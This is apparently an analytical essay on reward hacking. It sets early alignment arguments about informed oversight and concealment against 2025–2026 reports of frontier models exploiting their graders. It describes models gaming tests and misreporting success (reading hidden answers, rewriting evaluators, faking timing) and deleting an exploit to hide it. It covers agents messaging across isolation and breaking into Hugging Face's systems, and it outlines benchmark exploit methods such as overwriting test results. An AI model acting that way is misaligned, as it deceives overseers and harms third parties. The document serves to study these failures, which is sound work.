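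The critic asked what happens if the agent never thinks about attacking the overseer. It might have a thought about something unrelated that happens to trigger a flaw in the evaluation and earn a high reward. Training would then reinforce that thought. An overseer watching the agent's thinking would see no attack, because the agent isn't planning one.

Hubinger took the objection seriously and replied that overseers would need to know how each part of a model came about during training. If an attack takes at least a certain number of training steps to develop, an amplified overseer could check the intermediate models for a developing attack and retrain from just before it began. He conceded that the overseer must not be too easy to exploit. But he expected many natural attacks to depend on something the model knows and the overseer doesn't, and a solution to informed oversight would block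 those. He also expected the training process to be "quite a lot dumber than the model", so that the most concerning attacks would come from the model.

The critic answered that a dumb process can still search harder than a clever agent if it has much more computing power. A simple calculation shows the force of this. Suppose an agent stumbles on a flaw once in a million attempts, without looking for it. In a thousand attempts the chance of finding it at all is about 0.1%. In ten million attempts it is above 99.99%. A single success does not make a habit, but each rewarded success makes the next one more likely. (The calculation assumes that the flaw is within reach of ordinary exploration, and many flaws may not be.)

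Another of the critic's replies, from a 2019 discussion of Christiano's scheme, comes closer than anything else in these texts to predicting early failure. The critic argued that the agent and its overseer are both "pretty dumb" in the first rounds of amplification, so even a moderately smart training process could outdo them. Such a failure would involve weak agents and crude causes. Hubinger replied that the scheme would rely more on the human early on, and that the human would need tools good enough to understand simple models without help. He also expected training to change models slowly and smoothly, so that an earlier model, once amplified, could always oversee the current one. The critic doubted this because people sometimes see where a search is heading and jump straight to the end, and a future training method might do the same.

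They then discovered that they had been picturing different schemes. Hubinger meant an agent that learns by imitating the amplified overseer's answers, with a separate check on whether its workings are transparent. The critic thought that Christiano and the research organisation Ought planned to use RL for the answers as well. An agent trained by RL gains from every answer that the evaluator would overrate, while an agent trained by imitation gains from such an answer only if it is the one it should copy. Hubinger mostly agreed, and said he was more sceptical than Christiano about moving away from imitation. The critic concluded that Hubinger had been addressing an easier problem.

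Christiano wanted RL because he thought an agent limited to imitation would fall behind its competitors. His own example of how RL goes wrong, from the same discussions, involves a plan by the AI. A person wants to protect a network from attackers and rewards an AI whenever no attack seems to have happened. The AI looks for actions that it expects will convince the person that all is well, and it disables the means of noticing an attack, leaving the network unprotected. The critic described how the same result could come about without a plan. Someone with an imperfect attack detector tries many defences, one of them happens to make the detector report "no attack", and they do more of the same while the network remains unprotected.

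The early literature contains both accounts of what causes reward hacking. Christiano's wording leans towards a capable agent that looks for flaws, and Hubinger argued for that view explicitly, but by 2019 a well-informed reader had argued to them for the other account. Later experiments on what training selects can test both accounts.

### Why an agent would hide

Taylor and colleagues made the most general claim about concealment. In the introduction to their 2016 agenda, they argued that a learner aware of a defect in its objective has an incentive to hide it, because people who discovered the defect would correct it, and the corrected system would no longer pursue the learner's current goal. This incentive exists even if no one has punished the learner for being caught, but the learner must understand what its overseers would do if they knew, so the claim applies to fairly capable systems.

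Amodei, Olah and colleagues gave a simpler example. A cleaning robot might hide from people so that they can't tell it about new kinds of mess. It could learn to avoid people simply because being seen by them tended to lower its reward, which makes this an early case of pressure against detection.

In August 2019 AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, asked Christiano what evidence from more advanced systems he was waiting for (*Conversation with Paul Christiano*). He said one thing that could change his mind was an AI that behaves well so that people will trust it, intending to betray them later. If that happened "despite modest effort to prevent it", people would have learned that the worry was real. He also wanted to know how well simple oversight works, and how far AI systems acquire knowledge that simple overseers lack and exploit it to produce outcomes that are actually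 bad.

That last item restates the informed oversight problem as an open empirical question, three and a half years after he first posed it. He spoke of learning the answer "once we have more powerful AI systems", which supports the view that he expected the decisive evidence to come later. But he was asked about more advanced systems, so his answer could hardly have been about existing ones. He did not say how capable a system would have to be before it exploited such knowledge.

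In that interview, Christiano separated two concerns that discussions of concealment often conflate. The first is that people might be unable to tell an AI that is doing the right thing from one that is only pretending, even if they know what the right thing is. The second is that they might have no test for whether an output is right, and so could not select for right outputs in training. An AI can benefit from the lack of a test without pretending. Finding models that openly exploit bad tests therefore confirms the second concern but provides little evidence about the first.

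Hubinger's comments explain, as the retrospective claim does not, that he usually imagined oversight as part of what the model was trained on, which would give the model an incentive to make itself transparent. He recognised the risk that it would learn to game the transparency check instead. Using the check as a constraint, to accept or reject a model without giving it a smooth signal to optimise, would reduce that risk. He decided against this because he thought transparency was hard enough that training would need to push strongly towards it. He also expected many models with goals of their own to benefit from gaming the check whether or not training rewarded them for it.

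By 2019, at least one of these writers had seen that training on an oversight signal could teach a model to defeat it, and still favoured training on it. In 2025 the DeepMind plan advised nearly the opposite, which was to keep a monitor's findings out of the training signal. The early writers gave general reasons to expect a capable agent to hide what it does. Nobody in these discussions said that *only* training on an oversight signal would lead a model to do so, and that narrower claim came later.

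### Mundane failure in 2019

In March 2019 Christiano published an essay on what failure might look like, and people sometimes cite it as an exception to the focus on dramatic, superhuman threats. Its first half describes a slow decline that doesn't require any AI system to have a secret plan. Machine learning makes it easier to pursue goals that people can measure, so those goals gradually crowd out the ones people care about. For example, a police force reduces reported crimes instead of crime, and an adviser learns to persuade someone instead of helping them find out what is true.

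The essay does anticipate crude causes, since each example relies on a numerical measure that any competent person knows is imperfect. It also allows for early failures. Christiano thought that for a while people would recognise these problems, improve the measures and add restrictions by hand, and that the serious damage would come later, when the systems had become too complex for human reasoning to repair in this way. On this view, an agent caught rewriting a test while engineers can still lock the test file is an ordinary early failure.

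The second half concerns systems that seek influence. Christiano suggested that training might produce them by accident, because behaving well is a good way to gain influence while people are watching. Early on, they would make themselves useful and look harmless. Attempts to weed them out depend on overseers, whether people or other systems, knowing more than the system they oversee. Here concealment does depend on relative ability, and the dangerous moment comes when the system can outthink its overseers and those attempts fail.

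The essay is better evidence about the expected order of failures than about their expected dates. It puts correctable failures before uncorrectable ones, and simple optimisation of bad measures before strategic deception. It does not predict how common the correctable failures would be, or whether developers would make the effort to fix them.

### Whether it is fair to score these texts

Many of these texts were not meant as predictions. Christiano wanted methods of oversight that would keep working however capable the agent became. A researcher with that aim looks for the agent most likely to break a method. If the researcher writes only about very capable agents, it doesn't follow that they expect crude oversight to work on weaker ones.

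Christiano wrote that if the reward function has problems, a powerful agent may tend to exploit them. This does not imply that a weak agent won't, so evidence of weak agents exploiting graders is compatible with his statement and even mildly supports it. It would count as a failed forecast only if he had said that powerful agents alone do this, and that claim appears in none of the texts discussed here.

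His numbers were also rough. He told AI Impacts that failing to align AI might make the future 10% worse in expectation, but said he had made up the 10%. He put the odds that a non-trivial alignment problem exists at perhaps two to one, and said he would give different numbers if asked again. These figures can't usefully be treated as calibrated predictions, and none of them concerned the ability level at which oversight would fail.

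On the other hand, people choose research topics partly because of what they expect to matter. Someone who expected faulty test scripts to be the main obstacle for the next decade might have studied test scripts. The three 2018 papers also imply that human judgement works tolerably well on simpler tasks, since they say it fails *if* a task is too complicated. In the AI Impacts interview, Christiano said that his arguments depend on empirical claims about AI, and that those claims would increasingly be tested.

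However, the topics researchers chose are weak evidence of what they expected, because researchers also consider what others will do without them. A company whose coding agent deletes tests has a commercial reason to fix the problem, since customers will notice that the code doesn't work. Far fewer people in 2018 had a reason to work on tasks that nobody could evaluate. An early alignment researcher could therefore have expected crude reward hacking to be common and still left it to others.

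It seems fair to score the early writers on what they asserted, including their conditional claims, but not on what they left out. Still, if the most common failures involve graders that they deliberately set aside, their work was less useful as a practical guide to those failures, even though none of their predictions was wrong.

### Expectations that evidence can check

The table separates claims that people tend to merge. The last three rows list views that the retrospective account attributes to the early writers or to their period, but that none of the texts above supports.

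| Expectation | Source | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A human can train an AI at the start because the human is smarter | Christiano in the 80,000 Hours interview, though he still counted training under a smarter overseer as an unsolved problem | Able overseers who try hard but still reward bad work from weak agents |
| Human judgement becomes inadequate when tasks are too complicated to evaluate directly | The 2018 papers on debate, amplification and reward modelling | Reliable unaided judgement on such tasks, or frequent failure on easy ones |
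| Reward hacking already happens, and gets worse with complicated rewards and longer tasks | Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016 | Rates that fall as tasks grow longer and rewards more complicated |
| A powerful RL agent tends to find flaws in its reward function | Christiano's post on reward engineering | Highly capable agents that leave known, reachable flaws alone under RL |
| The most concerning attacks come from the model's own reasoning | Hubinger, whose username is evhub, in the 2019 comments | Serious exploits that training selected in models with no plan to exploit anything |
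| A training process with enough computing power finds flaws without any plan by the agent, even when the agent is weak | Hubinger's critic, probably Wei Dai | Exploits that appear only in agents able to reason about the grader |
| An agent that knows of a defect in its objective has an incentive to hide it | Taylor and colleagues, 2016 | Capable agents that know of a defect and routinely report it, at a cost to their reward |
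| People can patch bad measures for a while, until systems become too complex | Christiano's essay of March 2019 | Patches that fail from the start, or that keep working on very complex systems |
| AI systems exploit knowledge that simple overseers lack | An open question for Christiano in the AI Impacts interview, not a prediction | Simple overseers who keep up with agents that know much more than they do |
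| Weak agents will not exploit weak graders | **No text supports this**, and the cases from 2013 to 2018 contradict it | Already refuted before 2020 |
| Oversight will fail only once agents are superhuman in general | **No text supports this**; the 2016 problem statement contradicts it | A generally weaker agent that defeats a careful overseer |
| Models hide exploits only when training penalises detection | **No text supports this**; it is a later claim | Concealment in models that never faced such a penalty |

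## Frontier models caught exploiting their graders, 2025–2026

Before 2020, most systems caught exploiting their graders were small programs built for a single task. By 2025, AI companies were training general language models to write software, and outside evaluators were testing those models on long tasks graded by scripts. The evaluators were measuring the models' capabilities, and they came across reward hacking because it produced scores that could not be right.

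### METR's study of o3

METR tests its tasks on people and AI agents before using them, partly to make cheating hard. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) reports that the newest models cheated anyway. Most of its examples come from o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers.

In one task, the agent must write a fast program for a numerical calculation. The scorer works out the correct answer, runs the agent's program and compares its result with that answer. o3 submitted a program that searched the running scorer for the correct answer and returned it. The program also disabled a step that the scorer needed for accurate timing, so the program appeared to take almost no time. In another case, o3 redefined equality between results so that every comparison came out true. On a set of programming-contest problems, it replaced the evaluator with one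 that always reported success.

There is good evidence that o3 planned these exploits. It wrote a note in its code explaining that the program returns the stored answer if it can find one and otherwise does the real calculation, so o3 had distinguished being scored from being used. OpenAI also ran a METR classifier over o3's chain of thought for 2,752 of METR's past queries and sent METR the 15 most suspicious cases and 10 random ones. The flagged reasoning discussed reward hacking in much the same terms as o3's visible output.

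METR searched for reward hacking in two ways, because its two sets of tasks produce different kinds of score. On RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems, cheating can produce implausibly high scores. Researchers read the highest-scoring runs, and in the three families of tasks where they found reward hacking, they then read every run. This turned up far more cases, because many attempts to cheat had failed and so had not produced high scores. HCAST, a broader set of software tasks, caps all scores at 1 and often records only success or failure, so a successful cheat gets the same score as any other success. For these tasks, METR used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to read the runs and flag suspicious ones. Both methods raised many false alarms, and researchers checked the flagged runs by hand.

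METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST. On RE-Bench the rate was about 30%, more than 43 times higher, and on one task o3 hacked in every run. These figures are for an earlier version of o3, but METR saw similar results with the version that OpenAI released. METR suggested several reasons for the gap. On RE-Bench the model could see the entire scoring function, which made it easier to bypass and may have prompted the model to consider doing so. The RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and METR ran them with different supporting software. METR could not separate these explanations without controlled experiments.

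The gap may also exist partly because METR checked RE-Bench runs more thoroughly. Researchers read whole families of runs there, including the failures, whereas on HCAST they relied on a monitor they called crude. The choice of tasks also affects the rate. If o3 always hacks one task, running that task more often raises the average without any change in o3. The 30% is therefore a poor guide to how often o3 would cheat in ordinary work.

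METR thought its counts might be significant underestimates. It compared the two search methods on RE-Bench runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). The high scores revealed three cases and the monitor found four, with two in common, so METR knew of five in total. Wildlife surveys estimate a total from two such counts by multiplying them and dividing by the overlap. Here that gives 3 × 4 ÷ 2 = 6, one more than METR knew about. This estimate is rough, because the counts are tiny and the calculation assumes that the two methods miss cases independently. Subtle exploits probably escape both, in which case the real shortfall is larger.

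The count also depends on what qualifies as reward hacking. On one task, the agent often wrongly assumed that it had access to the answers to some contest problems and wrote code to read them. METR counted these runs, even though the answers weren't available, because the habit might come from reward hacking in training. It excluded another task where models used operations that the instructions prohibited, because the models might have forgotten the instructions.

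METR then tested whether o3 could tell that users didn't want such solutions. It showed o3 the model's plan to return the stored answer and asked ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention. o3 answered no every time, although it reliably answered yes on some other tasks. METR contrasts this with the CoastRunners boat, which had no general knowledge of the game and so could not have known that it was cheating. However, o3's answers don't prove that it made this judgement while writing the code, because the question may have prompted the judgement.

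METR got somewhat better evidence by adding four different instructions to one task and running each version 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and o3 still planned a hack in most runs. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned a hack in 14 of the 20 runs. With so few runs, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 85%. METR also thought o3 would probably notice that the scenario was contrived.

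The people METR paid to attempt its tasks rarely did anything similar. They had a financial incentive to score well, but METR knew of only one comparable case among them. (People had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and on rare occasions they did.)

None of these scores were used to train o3. METR assumes that its tests resemble o3's training tasks, so it treats the behaviour as a sign of what training had already taught the model.

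### A measurement that cheating spoiled

METR usually looks for successful cheats and excludes them from its estimates of what a model can do. This approach stopped working a year after the o3 study, when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same supporting software. Some of the model's intermediate submissions contained code to reveal a hidden set of tests. On another task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

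METR was trying to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
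| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

Suppose, for example, that a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It succeeds on three without cheating, cheats on four and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 30% and the time horizon is shorter than 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is longer than 16 hours. If the evaluator discards the cheating runs, the model succeeds on three out of six, or 50%, which puts the horizon at 16 hours.

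METR's standard method can underrate a model that could have done the task but cheated because that was quicker. Counting cheats as successes credits the model with skill it hasn't shown. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models in software and research tasks. It also cautioned that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

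### How often models cheat

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, where an agent has to find a hidden string called a flag. AISI counts a shortcut as cheating if it falls outside the task's rules and defined scope. It used a model to read the full record of each run and pick out such shortcuts. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that every model in the analysis attempted to cheat in some runs without being prompted to.

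The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 14.1% of runs (67 of 475), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. AISI found no clear trend between capability and cheating rate, and concluded that the details of a model's training substantially affect the rate. With only five models, however, AISI could have detected only a strong trend. Over 475 runs, chance could shift GPT-5.4's rate by about three percentage points in either direction, so the three OpenAI models may not differ.

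AISI describes these rates as lower bounds, because its monitor may miss some attempts. But they are too broad to be a count of grader exploits, because they cover searching the internet for solutions and attacking systems outside the task, as well as probing the evaluation software for answers. They also include failed attempts.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a newsletter summary, reports that METR found cheating in 16% of successful runs on the hardest tasks. Leaving out failed runs can change the rate a great deal. For example, if a model succeeds in 20 of 100 runs and cheats in four of those successes, it cheated in 20% of its successful runs but succeeded by cheating in only 4% of all runs.

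o3's 0.7% on HCAST and GPT-5.6 Sol's 12.6% in AISI's tests come from different tasks, definitions and detection methods, so the two rates don't show that cheating has become 18 times more common. The figures in this section do support the claim that models from more than one company try to exploit their tests without being told to, often enough to distort the results.

### Benchmarks that give full marks for no work

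Evaluators often discover a flaw in a grader only after a model has exploited it. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for flaws in advance. They built BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to study how a benchmark works, list its weaknesses and write an exploit meant to score as high as possible without solving any of the tasks. The exploit must run through the benchmark's official procedure and use only information and actions available to a model taking the test.

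BenchJack produced near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks. In the notation used earlier, B was close to 1 on almost every task while the agent did nothing to earn any U. In one of the nine, SWE-bench Verified, agents repair real software and the benchmark then runs tests on the result. The tests run in an environment that the agent's submission can alter, and the grader accepts whatever results they produce, so a nine-line file can change every result to a pass. Wang and colleagues list 219 flaws across the ten benchmarks. The most common causes of exploits that worked on nearly every task were poor separation between agent and grader, and graders that relied on output the agent could change.

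These results show what an agent could get away with, but they give little evidence of how often agents do it. BenchJack prompted its agent to look for exploits and gave it the benchmark's code to study, whereas a model taking the test is instructed to do the task. Wang and colleagues do cite one case from outside an audit. The coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 had a reported score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, but it got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying the official fixes from the software's version history. If it would otherwise have failed those tasks, its score without the copying would have been about 61%.

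Wang and colleagues also write that METR saw o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reward-hack in more than 30% of evaluation runs, which overstates METR's 2025 study. METR reported a rate of about 30% only for o3 on RE-Bench, and it gave no overall rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

A coding agent blocked almost all the original exploits in one round of patching, but BenchJack found new ones when Wang and colleagues ran it again. Only four of the patches had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. On the four benchmarks with sounder designs, repeated rounds of attack and repair brought the share below 10%. On two of those, BenchJack found no further exploits, though a different attacker might. Where the agent and the grader run in the same process, patches to the code were easy to get round, so fixing the grader means redesigning the benchmark.

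### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied the agents' records at OpenAI. Their findings are relevant to oversight because of what the agents were trying to do.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the test, ExploitGym. An agent has to exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a flag as proof. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible because the weakness could not be exploited. Agents given these tasks began to look for other ways to pass, and within hours they had found a general method for working out the correct flags.

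The agents held back from relying on the flags they already had because, from their reading of the paper on ExploitGym, they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained a flag as well as whether it was correct. According to METR, OpenAI had not implemented that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully with those flags. Instead, they spent days trying to defeat the check. METR judged that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work and seemed "primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" rather than by stealing answers. About 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from each other had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

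OpenAI's technical report instead describes the agents as trying to find solutions online. METR's account seems to fit the evidence better, since the agents already had the flags and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. But METR's account is limited by the conditions of the study. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI with roughly 1,300 very long records to examine, and METR says they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI chose the dates they studied and could redact non-public information. Their scope did not include how training had produced the behaviour.

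OpenAI's figures show that the cheating was closely connected to tasks that agents could not solve. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved in OpenAI's internal tests. These 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. AISI saw similar behavior when it accidentally set an impossible task. The model persistently tried to cheat, and at one point ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. AISI reports that no damage was done.

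The ExploitGym agents reasoned at length about what the grader would accept, then acted on a wrong prediction. This planning looks more like Christiano's powerful agent searching for flaws in its reward than the critic's unthinking process that stumbles on one. But the setting was unusual, and OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and supporting software that ChatGPT uses.

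### What developers report about training

The informed oversight problem concerns rewards in training, which outside evaluators rarely see. After the incident, OpenAI reviewed the training of the models involved and found agents that had cheated and been rewarded for it. One agent had to recreate a software library that it could test with inputs but not access directly. It found a way to reach the original and copied it into its submission. The copy earned a positive reward, and training reinforced the behaviour.

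This kind of cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident, although the vast majority was more mundane, such as finding answers on public websites or in version histories. OpenAI says it has patched most of the reward hacks it has observed. Those patches don't address hacks it hasn't observed, and it identified new cases here only by searching old records in hindsight. It also notes that developers sometimes want an intelligent agent to find shortcuts, which makes it hard to decide during training what should count as cheating.

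Anthropic also reported a case in its risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, which Wang and colleagues cite. A model deleted its exploit after running it, an example of concealment as well as reward hacking.

A company that searches its records carefully and publishes what it finds can look worse than one that does neither. Outside evaluators only partly correct for this. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post on GPT-5.6 Sol before it appeared. METR says it made no changes to its conclusions as a result, but that readers should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. For its report on the four companies, METR let any participant withdraw silently and redact non-public information. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment. A company's absence from the published cases is therefore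 weak evidence that its models behave well.

### How far below superhuman the models were

The retrospective claim depends on these models being well below superhuman when they exploited their graders, which is a fair description of o3. METR later estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a more recent OpenAI model, had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes (range 75 to 350 minutes), meaning it fails about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person that long. METR considered this in line with the trend, and the earlier o3 was probably below that level. METR's researchers could also recognise o3's exploits by reading its output and code, though some cases required familiarity with the task.

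The lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.3 hours, is about four times the estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes that figure as roughly on par with Claude Opus 4.6, and equates the highest estimate, 270 hours, to nearly seven weeks of full-time work. Even a 270-hour time horizon would not by itself make the model superhuman, because the scale consists of tasks that people can complete. Time horizons also cover only certain kinds of work, and a model can solve mathematical problems that most mathematicians can't while still making ordinary mistakes in software.

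The models that METR caught in 2025 can safely be described as well below superhuman. By July 2026, that description is safe only when applied to a specific task. OpenAI reports that the agents in the Hugging Face incident discovered new security vulnerabilities and overcame the defences of production systems. METR adds that the agents together achieved things that even long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone. An overseer therefore could not assume that it was much more capable than the group, though these reports don't establish that any one agent was better than the best human specialists.

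The overseer's lead also depends on how much there is to read. In 2025, METR's researchers could read suspicious runs themselves. The Hugging Face investigation involved far too many long records for that, so they used AI agents, including copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the ExploitGym experiments. This was a rough form of amplification, and the copies made mistakes. METR found several cases of misconduct that its automated search had missed, and could not rule out others.

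## Experiments on what makes models exploit graders

Researchers can rarely tell from records of a finished model why it exploits its graders. METR could see that o3 planned some of its exploits, but not how it had come to make such plans. In experiments, researchers can change the training, the task or the grader and observe the effect. This can help to show whether exploits come from planning by the model or from selection by training, the question on which Hubinger and his critic disagreed in 2019.

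### How training selects an exploit

Suppose that in 1% of its attempts at a coding task, an agent tries a shortcut that always scores 1. In the other 99%, it does honest work, which has a 20% chance of scoring 1 and otherwise scores 0. The average reward, R̄, is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.208.

Many RL algorithms compare the reward an action earns with the average reward the agent can expect. The difference is usually called the advantage (*Neural Replicator Dynamics*, 2019). The shortcut has an advantage of 0.792 and honest work −0.008, so training makes the shortcut more common.

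The replicator equation, which comes from evolutionary game theory, describes how fast this happens. If pᵢ is the share of attempts that use method i, and rᵢ is the average reward for that method, then

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(rᵢ − R̄).

*Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (2021) shows that PPO, a widely used RL algorithm, follows this equation in the limit of very small steps if its reward estimates are accurate. For steps of finite size η, the corresponding rule multiplies each share by exp(ηrᵢ), then rescales the shares so they sum to 1. The two rewards in the example differ by 0.8, so each update multiplies the ratio of shortcuts to honest attempts by exp(0.8η), or about 1.083 when η = 0.1.

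| Updates | Attempts that use the shortcut | Average reward | Attempts that complete the task honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.21 | 19.8% |
| 20 | 4.8% | 0.24 | 19.0% |
| 40 | 19.9% | 0.36 | 16.0% |
| 60 | 55.1% | 0.64 | 9.0% |
| 80 | 85.9% | 0.89 | 2.8% |
| 100 | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.6% |

This looks like a successful training run to a developer who watches only the reward. The rule uses only how often the agent tries each method and what the method scores. The agent doesn't need a plan to deceive anyone, and it doesn't need to represent the shortcut as a shortcut.

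The speed depends on the example's assumptions. If honest work succeeded 90% of the time, the shortcut would take about 460 updates to reach half of all attempts, instead of 57. An agent that gets better at honest work during training may therefore never rely on the shortcut. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) derives a slightly different rule for ordinary gradient ascent, under which rare methods grow more slowly. With the same step size, the shortcut would then need about 12 times as many updates to reach half. An agent that makes only 100 attempts also has a 37% chance of never trying the shortcut.

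Real training runs show the same pattern of rare discovery and rapid growth. In *SimHack*'s (2026) coding experiments, the same starting model hacked at very different rates under different training recipes, and repeated runs of a single recipe began hacking at different times. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations*, standard training produced hack rates of up to 100%. Some of the behaviour that training selects doesn't look like an attack on the grader. Models in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) were asked to find a general logical rule. After RL, they stopped looking for rules and listed the answer for each case, because the verifier checked only the answers.

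### Language models in the gridworlds

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained language models on the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid-based games that DeepMind researchers published in 2017. Some of the games have an observed reward, which the models are trained on, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designers wanted. The observed reward corresponds to B and the hidden reward to U, so researchers can compute both, which they can't do in most real work.

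The models were versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of attempts at the same task (four in this study) and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If one attempt scores 1 and the other three score 0, the model becomes more likely to repeat the first, whatever the reason for its success. Before training, all the models scored near the bottom on every game and none had a gap between observed and hidden reward, but RL on the observed reward produced one.

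In Boat Race, a simplified relative of CoastRunners, the agent earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. The trained models stepped back and forth over a single arrow. The models with 7 and 14 billion parameters earned an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0, compared with roughly 50 for a model that completes laps.

The loop earned no more reward than racing properly. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a larger model that Çağatan and Zhao tested without training it on the game, completed laps and earned an observed reward of 24. The smaller models found the loop immediately and never completed a lap, so GRPO had no laps to reinforce. Selection can only reinforce behaviour the agent already produces, and it may favour a poor strategy because the agent found it first.

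In Island Navigation, the smaller models seem to have mistaken water for the goal, probably because entering either one ends the game. Each step loses the agent a point, so an agent that walked straight into the water lost fewer points than one that wandered for a long time, and GRPO reinforced walking into the water. Training can therefore entrench a behaviour that rests on a misunderstanding. This was not reward hacking, since the score stayed poor.

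In a third game, Absent Supervisor, a short path carries a penalty that the observed reward includes only when a supervisor is present. After training, the 14-billion-parameter model had an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25. This gap doesn't show that the model learned to misbehave when unsupervised. An agent that ignores the supervisor will also have a gap, because the observed reward leaves out some of its penalties. The larger models that Çağatan and Zhao tested without training took the short path whether or not the supervisor was there, and their gap was also about 15 points.

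Çağatan and Zhao tried judging individual steps instead of whole attempts, prompting the models to explore, giving them a longer memory of their own moves, and adding a bonus for randomness. None of these stopped the models from settling on the exploit. The study is limited because its prompts didn't include the aim of the game. When Çağatan and Zhao told an untrained Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in Boat Race, its hidden reward rose from −9 to 22, so ignorance of the task explains part of the failure. But that model still did much worse than Qwen3-235B-Thinking did without being told.

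### Models before and after RL

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner built eight settings to test whether RL makes models more likely to exploit graders they did not encounter in training. A customer service agent can avoid sending angry customers the link for rating its work. An email assistant can hide a message that recommends replacing the assistant. A sales agent short of its quota can log invalid sales, and a data entry agent can invent a summary of an article whose file is empty. Two coding settings include a test that expects a wrong answer, and two multiple-choice settings attach a high reward to a wrong or misaligned choice.

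Every frontier model tested exploited the grader at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often. In the data entry setting, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the empty file, read the scoring script, saw that it checked only the format, and made up a summary.

To isolate the effect of RL, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, the developers had produced the second model by training the first with RL on reasoning tasks. The second model exploited graders more often in every pair, by between 32% and 170% in relative terms. The smallest rise came from a pair whose first model had already learned from the written reasoning of RL-trained models. On average, exploitation rose by 301% in the coding settings, a fourfold increase, and by 43% in the others. The effect was therefore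 strongest on tasks that resembled the models' training, which was largely on mathematics and code, but it extended to other tasks.

Part of the rise may reflect ability rather than inclination, because some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the data entry task to exploit it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also had no access to the frontier models' training, so they could not say how much of the exploitation came from training that rewarded exploits and how much from the general style of reasoning that RL produces.

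*Reward Hacking Benchmark* makes a similar comparison on longer tasks, such as building a data pipeline or tracing a fault through server logs. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and initial training on text. V3 was then trained mainly on examples, while R1-Zero was trained directly with RL. On the same tasks, V3 exploited the grader in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%.

That ratio is less reliable than it looks, partly because the models differ in all their training after the initial stage. R1-Zero's higher rate could also reflect the absence of something in V3's training that discourages exploits. V3's rate also rests on very few events. The benchmark ran ten instances of each of six steps in every task family, so a single exploit would be about 1.7% of a family's 60 steps, yet the rates listed for V3 are lower than that, at 0.4% to 0.8% in each family. The overall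 difference is large enough to hold despite this problem, but the figures for separate task families deserve little weight. *EvalSafetyGap* treats the comparison as suggestive evidence about one family of models, which seems right. Together with the four pairs, the comparison makes a fairly strong case that current RL training increases exploitation.

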